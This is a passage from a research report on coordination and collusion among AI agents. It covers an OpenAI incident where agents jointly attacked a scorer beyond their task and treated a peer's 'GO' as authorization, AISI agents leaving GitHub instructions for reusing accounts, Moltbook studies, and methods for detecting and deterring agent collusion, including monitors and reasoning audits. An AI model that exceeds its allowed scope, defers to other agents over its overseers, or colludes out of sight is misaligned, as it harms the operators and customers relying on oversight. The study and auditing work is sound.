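The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

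The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could ask others to wait while it used a shared resource, or invite them to veto a plan. In one case, an agent waited for objections and then took over a job from a partner that had stopped responding. The partner thanked it after returning. In another, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. But agents also ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's work.

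METR's account of personal mailboxes shows how hard it is to tell copying from separate invention. One agent created a mailbox on July 9 and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without seeing the first mailbox. The idea then caught on slowly. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came hours later, when an agent looked at another agent's mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention.

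Digital signatures spread in a similar way. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages so that others could check who had written them. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had published signing keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and also began signing, so a convention can outlast the agents that invented it as long as the record survives.

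#### Why agents joined the attack

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR's wider analysis points more to a shared goal than to the apparent peer pressure here. An AI model sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could assign several reasons to each. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. The labels also had no category for agents that treated others' conduct as permission, so they can't show how common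 that was. Hundreds of agents with the same goal might all have joined after reading the same announcement, even if none cared what the others did.

Individual cases provide better evidence of influence. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because the action it was considering was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

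Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could use the results. Other agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, especially among agents with little budget left. METR did not notice any agents free-riding by using the group's findings while leaving the shared work to others. One agent's success did not harm the others in this test, so the absence of free-riding is less remarkable than it would be among competing firms.

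OpenAI ran all of these agents, so the incident is only indirect evidence about agents with different operators. Most of the activity came from one internal model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later test on the same kind of task, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

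### Messages left on a public site

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller case in which the channel was public. In July 2026, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. One agent left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Anderson identifies the agents as copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

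The messages stayed online, so the agents didn't have to run at the same time for this to work. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they didn't have to break out of a closed system either. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge as intended. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 10 of the 122 runs, and says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

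AISI ran every agent in the exercise, so this case too is only indirect evidence about independent operators. But another company's agent could have read the messages on GitHub, unlike those on OpenAI's internal board.

### Moltbook, where agents have many operators

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Its agents belong to many people and run on various models, mostly through the open-source program OpenClaw. They can post, comment and vote in topic-based communities. Early reports claimed that the agents had founded a religion and were inventing a private language, which would be substantial coordination among agents with different operators.

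It is unclear how many independent operators were active on Moltbook. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A security flaw also let people post directly as any agent. What looks like a group of independent agents on Moltbook could therefore be one operator with many accounts, or a person writing the posts.

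#### How much people steered

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted on their own. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent at regular intervals of four hours or more, but a person can prompt it at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours give a value of about 0.1, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 15 hours give a value well above 1.

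Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The best support for this method comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. One would expect this if people were actively using those accounts, but irregular timing can have other causes, including the shutdown itself. An agent with ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 would score about 1.5 for irregularity, so the result depends on how one treats the outage. Li's signs of human involvement in the text of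 posts, such as promotional language, also didn't match the timing measure. I would treat the percentages as rough, but they are a good reason not to take a viral post as evidence of what agents do by themselves.

#### Votes and bursts of attention

Upvotes on Moltbook were distributed very unevenly. Li cites an analysis that found a Gini coefficient of 0.979, where 0 means an equal distribution and 1 means that one recipient got them all. Karma, the score based on votes, would therefore provide little information about most agents. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data, with timing coordinated to within a second. Their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. Li calls this bot farming, and timing that exact suggests a common controller more than an agreement between operators.

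*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) detects possible coordination from bursts of activity. It counts an episode whenever enough different agents act on the same new post or comment within a short time. It then links agents that appear in the same episode, and strengthens the link with each further episode they share. Repeated links are more informative than a single burst because agents that aren't coordinating may all respond to one interesting post, but are less likely to respond together repeatedly.

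Over 98% of the bursts lasted less than a day. Posts with bursts had about six times as many early interactions as similar posts without them, and about 3.4 times as much exposure in snapshots of the site's feeds. The difference in interactions partly results from the method, because a post needs several early interactions to count as having a burst. The difference in exposure could mean that bursts make posts more visible, or that visible posts attract bursts. Mukherjee and colleagues don't claim that the bursts caused the exposure, and they note that nobody has confirmed which bursts were coordinated.

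#### Solving problems together

The most widely quoted measure of cooperation on Moltbook is a success rate of 6.7%. It comes from Yee and Koh's *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026), which covers 90,704 agents over the site's first three weeks. *Governance by Design* (2026) credits it to Yee and Sharma, perhaps in an earlier version of the paper, and interprets it as a sign of detectable but unreliable coordination.

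Yee and Koh studied technical discussions in which AI agents worked on tasks nobody had assigned them. Of 60,045 discussions, 164 had at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of activity. The researchers scored each of the 164 from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for containing code, 0.3 for the quality of the comments, 0.2 for including tests and 0.2 for code with valid syntax. Eleven scored at least 0.5, which counted as success.

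Under this formula, a discussion without code can't score above 0.3. Five agents who explained in words how to fix a bug would count as having failed, even if the fix worked. Discussions among several agents also scored much lower than comparable ones with a single agent, but Yee and Koh acknowledge that agents may have gathered around harder problems. The study therefore shows that agents on Moltbook rarely produced tested code together, which is a much narrower finding than a general failure to cooperate.

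Their evidence on how behaviour spreads has a similar weakness. They treated a phrase of two to five words as spreading if more than one agent used it, even if the agents wrote it independently. They counted 8.6 million "adoptions" this way in a dataset of about 2.7 million interactions. Of 10,323 chains of apparent copying, only six involved behaviour rather than wording or skills, too few to analyse.

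### Why copies coordinated more than strangers

OpenAI's agents divided up work, followed a coordinator and took risks for each other within days. No coordination measured on Moltbook is close to this level. Several explanations are plausible, but the cases differ in too many ways to test any of them by comparing these cases alone.

The most important difference is probably that OpenAI's agents shared a goal. They faced the same kind of obstacle, and each discovery was useful to many others. Moltbook's agents had no common task and seldom built relationships. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents almost never commented in return when another agent commented on their posts. Agents that rarely interact more than once have little opportunity to reward cooperation or punish cheating.

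Speed may matter too. An agent that wakes every four hours can read and reply only about six times a day, so two such agents could need most of a day to ask a question, answer it and agree on a plan. OpenAI's agents worked continuously, some for days.

The agents may have understood each other's messages more easily because they ran on the same model. METR saw agents make sense of messages that seemed too short to follow, and suggests that similar models working on similar tasks shared enough context to do so. The Moltbook archive that Yee and Koh used doesn't record which model each agent ran on, so researchers can't use it to check whether agents on the same model worked together better.

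Training is another possible cause. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began because agents generalized from training in which they were supposed to work together. Anderson suspects that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent also taught them to defer to other agents, and thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way. If so, agents run by different operators could share the habit, because every firm that builds on such a model would get it. But Anderson also cites an experiment in which the risk of harmful ideas spreading between agents was easy to reduce.

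Part of the contrast may come from how people studied the cases. Investigators examined OpenAI's message board because something dramatic had happened there, and the 1,200 agents on it were a small minority of those launched. The Moltbook studies mostly averaged over the whole site. A group of 1,200 agents would be 1.3% of the accounts in Yee and Koh's data, and could coordinate closely without changing the averages much.

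Rival sellers' agents would have less reason to help each other than OpenAI's agents did, since sellers often compete for the same customers. But rivals also face common obstacles. If ten sellers' agents all fail the same automated listing check, the first to find a way around it may lose little by posting the method where the others can read it. Independently deployed agents might therefore find it easier to start working together to get around a platform's rules than to agree on a price.

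## How coordination can be detected

Similar behavior does not by itself show that agents coordinated. If ten sellers' agents all begin to evade the same listing check on the same day, one of them may have posted the method where the others could read it, or each may have found it separately because they run on the same model and met the same obstacle. Similarly, ten couriers may all raise their prices by 5% in the same week because they agreed to, because fuel costs more, because they bought the same demand forecast, or because they asked the same model what to charge.

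In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly agents bid when they share a model but never communicate. They had 20 models bid in simulated auctions, each under three sets of instructions, and removed the part of each bid explained by the item's features. At a low sampling temperature, the remainders were weakly correlated for two agents on the same model (0.053) and almost uncorrelated for two agents on different models (0.0001).

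The same paper shows how hard it would be to find such a trace in a real market. In 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, bidders the researchers treated as honest often bid alike for reasons that public information didn't explain. To keep false alarms at 5%, a test would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. Collecting more data doesn't lower that threshold, because the similarity between bidders is real rather than noise.

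But each explanation makes different predictions. If fuel costs explain the couriers' prices, the prices should fall again when fuel gets cheaper. If a shared model explains them, an agent should choose the same price even when it can't see its rivals, as Lee's Gemini sellers did when they opened at 3.00. If the couriers coordinated, there should be either a message that proposes the price or a reaction that makes undercutting unprofitable. Forcing one courier to cut its price is meant to reveal such a reaction.

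### Price screens

Screens are statistical tests for suspicious patterns in prices or bids. Idowu and colleagues describe how electricity regulators look for prices that bunch together and generators that withhold capacity at the same time. In public procurement, researchers have trained software on past cartel cases to recognize unusual spreads of bids and firms that take turns winning.

A simple screen for bids that are unusually close together divides their standard deviation by their average. Bids of 92, 100, 109 and 119 give about 10%. Bids of 118, 119, 121 and 122 give 1.3%, which might justify a closer look. An authority can run screens on thousands of tenders without access to anyone's software, then investigate the few that stand out.

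A shared model could trigger many false alarms. If it gives all the sellers the same opening price, the spread is zero before any of them has seen another's price. A cartel can avoid this screen by spacing out its bids. Honest outsiders can also mask a cartel that includes only some of the bidders, so newer screens test subgroups. Xu and colleagues add that a test that examines one seller at a time can't detect that two sellers' bids move together.

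### Regret audits

A regret audit measures how much more a seller could have earned by charging other prices, given what its rivals charged. Under competition this amount is close to zero, because no seller gains by changing its own price. It is larger for a cartel member, which could have earned more in every round by charging a different price.

In Lee's four-seller market, a seller charging the monopoly price of 2.05 earns 0.201 per round but could earn 0.355 by undercutting. Its regret is therefore 0.154, or 77% of its actual profit.

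Most sellers use several prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, therefore find the best replacement for each price separately and add up the gains:

$$R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\max_{q}\sum_{t}\pi_t(p)\,\bigl[u_t(q)-u_t(p)\bigr]$$

Here *T* is the number of rounds, π_t(*p*) is the probability that the seller charges *p* in round *t*, and *u_t*(*p*) is its profit at that price, which is the profit per unit (price minus unit cost) times the number of units it would sell. An easier test would compare the seller's profit with that of the best single price. Hartline and colleagues show that two sellers can both pass this test while earning more than they would under competition.

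The auditor can't observe what a seller would have sold at a price it didn't charge. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), which introduced the audit, therefore requires sellers to keep extra data and to give every possible price some chance of being charged in every round. Hartline and colleagues drop the second requirement. If a seller had no chance of charging some price, they make the assumption least favorable to the seller, which is that it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it might have charged. As a result, an honest seller that never tries low prices can fail the audit.

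A bigger problem is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. In Lee's market, a seller whose unit cost is about 1.74 instead of 1 would maximize its profit by charging the cartel price of 2.05 when its three rivals do. An auditor who can't rule out that cost has to accept the cartel price as competitive. Something similar happened in Hartline and colleagues' simulation, where two Q-learning sellers usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10 but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30, so under that assumption it would pass a threshold of 0.006.

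The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices and uses each at least 5% of the time. Hartline and colleagues' formula requires about 290 million rounds to distinguish a regret of 5% of the top price from one of 10% with 95% confidence. That figure is a worst-case guarantee. Their simulation gave usable estimates after a million rounds, but that is still more than most shops could supply.

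Finally, a seller can fail the test because it prices badly. Lee's GPT-5 nano sellers charged so much that they earned less than the competitive profit, so their regret would have been high even without successful collusion. Hartline and colleagues consider it acceptable to fail such sellers, since a firm that wants to maximize profit can easily get software that does so.

### Querying a pricing program

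An auditor who can query the pricing programs directly doesn't need to know costs or demand. In the preliminary draft *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) take two programs that have stopped learning and record what each would charge after every possible pair of prices. They then draw an arrow from each pair to the pair that follows it.

Two sellers choosing among three prices can form nine price pairs. In a competitive example, all nine lead straight to both sellers charging the low price. In a collusive example, any departure from the high price leads both sellers to charge the low price and then return to the high one. The auditor looks for bottlenecks like this low-price pair. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, the absolute correlations between the three main measures and the collusion index ranged from 0.57 to 0.67.

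The method can miss the harshest punishment, in which sellers respond to a price cut by charging the low price forever. Most of the arrows then lead to the low price, so the market looks competitive. The method would also be hard to apply to language models. The Q-learning sellers face only 225 situations, but Fish and colleagues' agents respond to long price histories and their own notes, so an auditor could only sample from the situations they might face.

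### Auditing a group against its best joint result

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits teams of agents that share a goal, such as dividing up software tasks. The auditor knows the value of every possible division, so it can calculate how far the team fell short of the best one. It can also calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more the agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. If two suspected colluders average 1 point of regret and the other agents average 6, the suspects' advantage is 5 points.

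In one experiment, researchers gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and had another language model score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, the channel raised the score by 0.51 on average. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no reliable effect on it. An auditor who read only the messages would therefore have found more collusion than the agents' choices showed.

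Some of those messages may have been ordinary teamwork. In the paper's example from an uninstructed pair, one agent says which task it will take and suggests avoiding duplicates. Reading the messages was more useful when the researchers told pairs to collude. A monitor that reported suspicious private messages to the whole team cut the pair's advantage from 3.8 to 0.4.

The method is hard to apply to rival sellers because they have no common goal against which to measure their performance. Their joint profit is highest at the cartel price, so a group that did badly by that standard would be good for customers. A platform could instead measure the total gain to buyers and sellers, but it would need to know every seller's costs and what buyers were willing to pay. The method also assumes that the auditor already knows which agents to suspect.

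### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they choose a price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested whether that reasoning matched the models' behaviour. It used nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of those models in markets with three. All sellers in a market ran on the same model, and each run lasted 300 rounds.

For two sellers, Lee and Park used another language model to list the causes and effects each agent mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting the agent's sales. They compared these with statistical tests of which variables helped predict which others. They also used a word list to classify each agent's stated intent as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and compared this classification with whether the agent priced below, above or close to its rival's last price. For three sellers, they checked whether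 the rivals an agent mentioned were the ones whose prices were statistically linked to its own.

The table shows six of the models. Lee and Park's two-seller collusion scores are too high because their benchmark profits don't follow from their demand formula, so the first column gives scores recalculated with the correct benchmarks.

| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Match between stated and actual causes (1 is perfect) | Gap between stated and actual intent (0 is none) |
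|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.69 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.90 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Lee and Park found no significant relationship, across nine models, between collusion and how accurately the models stated the causes of their behaviour. An auditor who looked for reasoning that didn't match behaviour would have picked the wrong suspects. Llama's stated causes were the least accurate, but it was selling at a loss, while GPT-5 earned more than the competitive profit even though its stated causes were the most accurate.

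Reading the reasoning for intent would have worked better on the Claude models, which priced cooperatively when their reasoning included a plan to do so. Lee and Park accept that a regulator could identify this coordination from the reasoning alone. The claim in the subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion is therefore too strong, especially as the study did not test a monitor tasked with flagging collusion. The study does show that accurate reasoning does not indicate that a model is innocent of collusion.

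Agents may be coordinating even if their reasoning contains no cooperative language. A search for cooperative words found none in the reasoning of any open model, including Mistral, whose three-seller markets were slightly more profitable than competition. The measure of behaviour can also miss coordination, because it counts two sellers that both hold the monopoly price as neutral. Lee and Park cite an experiment in which reasoning models used hints but mentioned them less than 20% of the time, so an agent's real reason for a price may never appear in its text. Language models can exchange secrets in messages that look ordinary to an overseer.

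### Who holds the evidence

These methods need information that different parties hold.

| Party | What it could see | What it would usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own agent's instructions, notes, messages and costs | Rivals' instructions and costs |
| Platform | All offers and trades on it, and messages sent through it | Costs, instructions and messages sent elsewhere |
| Model provider | The text that several rivals' agents send to its model | Anything the text leaves out, and often which customers compete |
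| Competition authority | Public prices, and records it can order others to produce | Anything that nobody kept |

A model provider may see several competitors' prices in one market, because pricing agents often include their rivals' past prices in the text they send to the model. The provider's terms and privacy law determine whether it keeps that text and may read it. If a firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the provider doesn't see any of the text.

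An investigator would have to combine these views. The platform's data might show that ten couriers raised their prices on a Tuesday. The operators' records would show whether fuel costs had just risen, and the provider's might show that all ten agents received the same advice. Several kinds of record would make this possible:

- Prices, sales and costs. A regret audit needs every price with the sales that followed and, if the agent chose at random, the probabilities. Hartline and colleagues suggest that vendors of pricing software could have to log the costs their clients enter.
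- Everything the agent read. With the instructions, notes, price history and exact model version, an auditor could repeat a decision with only the rival's price changed. The provider would have to keep the old version running.
- Messages between agents, including those sent outside the platform.
- The operator behind each account. When Xu and colleagues traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators, a standard measure of market concentration rose to about three and a half times its previous value. Tracing the funding of reviewers' accounts, or looking for repeated joint bursts of activity as MoltGraph does, can suggest such links but can't prove them.

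Idowu and colleagues point out that operators can copy or modify an agent at almost no cost, so records of an agent's decisions have to identify the version that made each one. Eschenbaum and Meylahn note that giving auditors access conflicts with firms' interest in keeping their data and software confidential. A shared archive of rivals' prices and costs would also help firms coordinate, so only the auditor should be able to read all of it.

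## Market and platform rules that reduce collusion

Regulators and platforms can make collusion harder without having to prove it. A cartel needs a price that all its members can find, a way to notice when one of them undercuts it, a punishment that undercutters fear, and enough profit to justify the effort. A rule can target any of these. But buyers and honest sellers often rely on the same prices, messages and records, so most rules also have some downside for them.

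### Taking away the common target

Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which container shipping companies publicly announced future price increases without committing to them. Such announcements let rivals find a common price before any of them risks charging it. The European Commission imposed no fines but made the companies stop publishing these non-binding intentions. A marketplace could similarly accept only prices at which customers can buy immediately. Customers would lose little except some advance warning of price rises.

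A platform that recommends prices can also give sellers a target to coordinate on. Hickok (2024) simulated a platform that used its private information about demand to suggest prices to sellers. When the sellers used pricing algorithms, the suggestions reduced average consumer surplus by 31%. Withholding the suggestions would mainly hurt new sellers, who know least about demand.

Requiring rivals to use different models is another option, but Lee's mixed markets were not reliably less collusive than markets with one model.

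Limits on messaging make it harder for agents to propose a target. Idowu and colleagues suggest restricting messages to what the task needs. Couriers' agents could then send each other a parcel's weight, address and time slot, but no free text. This would block an open offer to fix prices. However, Anthropic's pricing agents still matched each other's prices through a public board after losing their private channels, and agents can also signal through the timing or order of permitted messages. The limits would also prevent honest couriers from explaining an unusual delivery problem, and an agent might have no way to report a cartel.

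### Hiding price cuts from rivals

If rivals learn of a price cut late, the undercutter keeps its extra profit for longer. In theory, though, only a very long delay makes undercutting profitable. In Lee's four-seller market, if rivals retaliate permanently after *k* rounds, undercutting is profitable only when δ^*k* is below about 0.56. With one round a day and an interest rate of 10% a year, that requires a delay of about six years.

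The experiments suggest that shorter delays could still help, because language models don't make this calculation. When Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's price, the price index fell by about half. But a seller can often infer a rival's price cut from its own sales. For example, if one of Lee's four sellers makes its most profitable cut from the monopoly price, each rival's profit halves. More capable agents may be better at inferring this, which would make hiding prices less effective.

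Publishing only the average price hides which seller lowered its price. If one of four sellers goes from 2.05 to 1.61, the average falls by 0.11, so the others learn that someone has undercut them. They can still start a general price war, but they can't target the undercutter with bad ratings or a boycott.

Idowu and colleagues also propose giving agents pseudonyms that change over time, so that the agents can't form stable partnerships. This would make reputation records useless, because buyers couldn't connect a seller with its past conduct.

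Shoppers need current prices to find the cheapest seller, so delaying price information could reduce competition. A platform could show each shopper current prices without giving sellers a bulk feed. Sellers could still collect the prices by sending agents that pose as shoppers, and blocking frequent price checks would also block buyers' agents that compare prices often.

### Weakening the punishment

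An agent can't punish a price cut if it has forgotten the earlier price. Idowu and colleagues suggest periodically retraining or restarting agents, or giving them new partners. Q-learning sellers' high prices mostly disappeared when the sellers were given new partners. In *Sticky Collusion*, code reviewers stopped approving each other's work when both lost their memory.

Some habits would survive a memory reset, however. Lee's Gemini agents opened with a high price before they had any history, so a reset might send the price back up. Resets also erase useful knowledge. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, agents that were the only seller found the best price much less reliably without their notes.

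A platform could instead compensate a seller whose rivals punish it for cutting its price. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) in which the platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays out only if rivals respond by cutting theirs. If the guarantee is generous enough, every cartel member wants to cut first, so the cartel should collapse without the platform paying anything.

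A platform that rewards agents for defecting from collusion by cutting prices might end up paying for ordinary competition, because rivals also cut their prices when they compete honestly. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents could take turns colluding and defecting to collect the rewards.

### Giving price cutters more visibility

A marketplace can reward a price cut by showing the seller to more shoppers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied such rules in theory and in simulations with pricing algorithms. They found that the rules may need to depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally to produce benefits.

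In the two-seller market from the earlier experiments, the unit cost is 1, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. If the platform displayed only the cheaper seller, and alternated between the two when their prices were equal, competition would push the price down to 1, because the seller with the higher price would sell nothing.

But two patient sellers could still collude. Their joint profit would be highest at a price of about 1.80, where each would earn an average of 27.6 per round. A seller that slightly undercut the other would earn 55.2 once and nothing afterwards, so colluding is worth at least as much as undercutting if the discount factor is 0.50 or higher. Without the rule, the threshold is 0.39. Buyers would be about 11% worse off than under an ordinary cartel, because they would see one product at 1.80 instead of two at 1.92.

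Now suppose that a seller on display keeps its place until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than 0.30. A seller that cuts its price to 1.30 will keep its place, because a rival could replace it only by pricing below unit cost. It earns 28.3 each round, slightly more than its share of the cartel's profit, so even a perfectly patient seller would leave the cartel. Buyers would be about as well off as when both sellers are on display and compete at 1.47.

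Johnson and colleagues found in their theoretical analysis that a rule can reduce collusion even among sellers that are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations, more sophisticated rules led to low prices by making it harder for the algorithms to take turns serving customers and split the profits.

With this protection, buyers see fewer products, and a new seller with the same costs can't displace the seller already on display. The protection also depends on the platform's operator wanting low prices. In Affonso's simulation, the platform sold the top positions to the highest bidders, and shoppers ended up with worse products.

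### Taking away the gain

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies in the same two-seller market, with both sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1. The sellers had either the profit wording or the undercutting wording from Fish and colleagues' experiment. The remedies were:

- a warning in the instructions that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and may respond to sustained high prices;
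- a deduction from profit that grows with past overcharging, without telling the agents the formula;
- a third seller that charges a random price between 1.43 and 1.52.

The table shows results for the last 50 of 300 rounds, averaged over seven runs. Garra's index is based on prices, not profits.

| Remedy | Price, profit wording | Price index | Runs above competitive price | Price, undercutting wording | Price index |
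|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Deduction | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

The deduction imitates the damages a cartel can expect to pay. Each round, the simulation multiplies a seller's accumulated overcharges by the probability that a regulator would detect them. This probability depends mainly on how far average prices have exceeded the competitive level over the past 25 rounds. If prices stayed at the monopoly level, the probability would be 66%, and each seller would keep about 17 of its 33.8 profit after the deduction, less than the 22.3 it would earn by competing.

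Some collusion is still profitable after the deduction. If both sellers charged about 1.65, they would each keep nearly 27. Their average price of 1.51 was well below 1.65, so the formula's incentives alone don't explain how far prices fell.

A real regulator would also have to know the competitive price. If unit costs rose from 1.00 to 1.20, honest competitors would charge about 1.65, and a regulator that missed the change would deduct roughly a tenth of their profit.

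The third seller had the largest effect, although it wasn't trying to undercut anyone. It lowers the competitive price for the other two from 1.47 to 1.39, only about a fifth of the drop seen with the profit wording. But to add one, a regulator would need to find or subsidize a business with something to sell. Something similar happened when Free Mobile entered the French mobile market in 2012. According to Idowu and colleagues, the three existing operators had avoided low-cost offers, but after it arrived they launched cheap brands to protect their market share.

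### Escalating sanctions in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested sanctions on firms that divide products between them. They used Lin and colleagues' market, in which two firms compete by choosing how much to make of two products (Cournot competition), and each can make one of them more cheaply.

The researchers ran 90 games under each of three conditions. In one, the agents had no rules beyond maximizing profit. In another, their instructions prohibited coordinating output, specializing in a way that leaves a product to the rival, and restricting output to raise prices. In the third, an external program enforced a "governance graph", a public file that lists every status a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. It worked like this:

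1. A detector checks public data for firms that change output together, outputs that stay unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and firms concentrating on a single product.
2. If it finds enough evidence, the firm gets a warning.
3. If the pattern continues, the firm pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round. Repeated violations raise this to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200.
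4. A long enough streak of violations leads to temporary suspension from the market.
5. A firm that changes its behaviour can earn credits that reduce its fines, and eventually return to good standing.

Before each decision, agents read a notice with both firms' status and advice on how to recover.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

$$pS\geq\Delta\pi$$

where *p* is the probability of a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from it and Δπ is the gain from collusion. Under the market's formulas, competing firms earn about 1,444 each per round, and firms that split the products perfectly earn 1,800. To wipe out the gain of 356, a 35% fine would have to hit a colluding firm in at least 56% of rounds, and a 100% fine in 20%.

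The researchers scored each game from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much more the firms specialized in and dominated certain products than competing firms would. The table shows average scores, with 15 games per cell in the first six rows.

| Models | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
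| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All games | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of games scored severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Sanctions lowered the average score for all six combinations, including all three pairs from different providers. Those three pairs scored about the same as the single-model pairs, both without rules and with sanctions. Firms often triggered the detector even though they could read the rules. The program acted in 81 of the 90 games and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

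The score may be a poor measure of what customers paid. In earlier runs of this market, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, each product sells for 57.5, below the 63.3 it would sell for under competition. The score would still be 4, because each firm is so specialized.

It is also unclear how much the fines contributed, because the notices repeatedly advised agents to diversify across products, which is almost exactly what the score rewards. Testing the same notices without fines would help separate the two effects. The researchers also chose the sanction settings after trying several versions, whereas the prohibition was a fixed text.

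### Why one prohibition failed and another worked

The written prohibition barely changed the average score, but in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to avoid tacit collusion pushed prices well below the competitive level. Both experiments used GPT-5 mini, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. In the Cournot market, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the prohibition.

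A seller that sets one price can obey a ban on collusion by lowering that price. In the Cournot market, however, an agent has to judge how much specialization is too much, because even competing firms make more of the product that costs them less. The prohibition also told each agent to maximize its own firm's profit, which favours making more of that product.

The two experiments also measured different things. An agent could obey the ban on restricting output by making more of its cheaper product. This would lower the price for customers but could worsen the agent's score. GPT-5 mini's higher score might therefore reflect partial obedience.

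Keppo and colleagues' result rests on only five runs per condition, and prices fell so low that the instruction may have led the agents to avoid profit rather than to compete. Garra's warning had a smaller effect in a similar pricing market, but that test used a different model, and the warning only mentioned monitoring and possible penalties. Testing the same wording in both kinds of market, and reporting prices in each, would give much better evidence of whether prohibitions work.

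Agents are easy to modify, so an operator could escape a sanction by redeploying the agent as a new one. Penalties are therefore more likely to last if they apply to the operator instead of the agent.

### Certification before deployment

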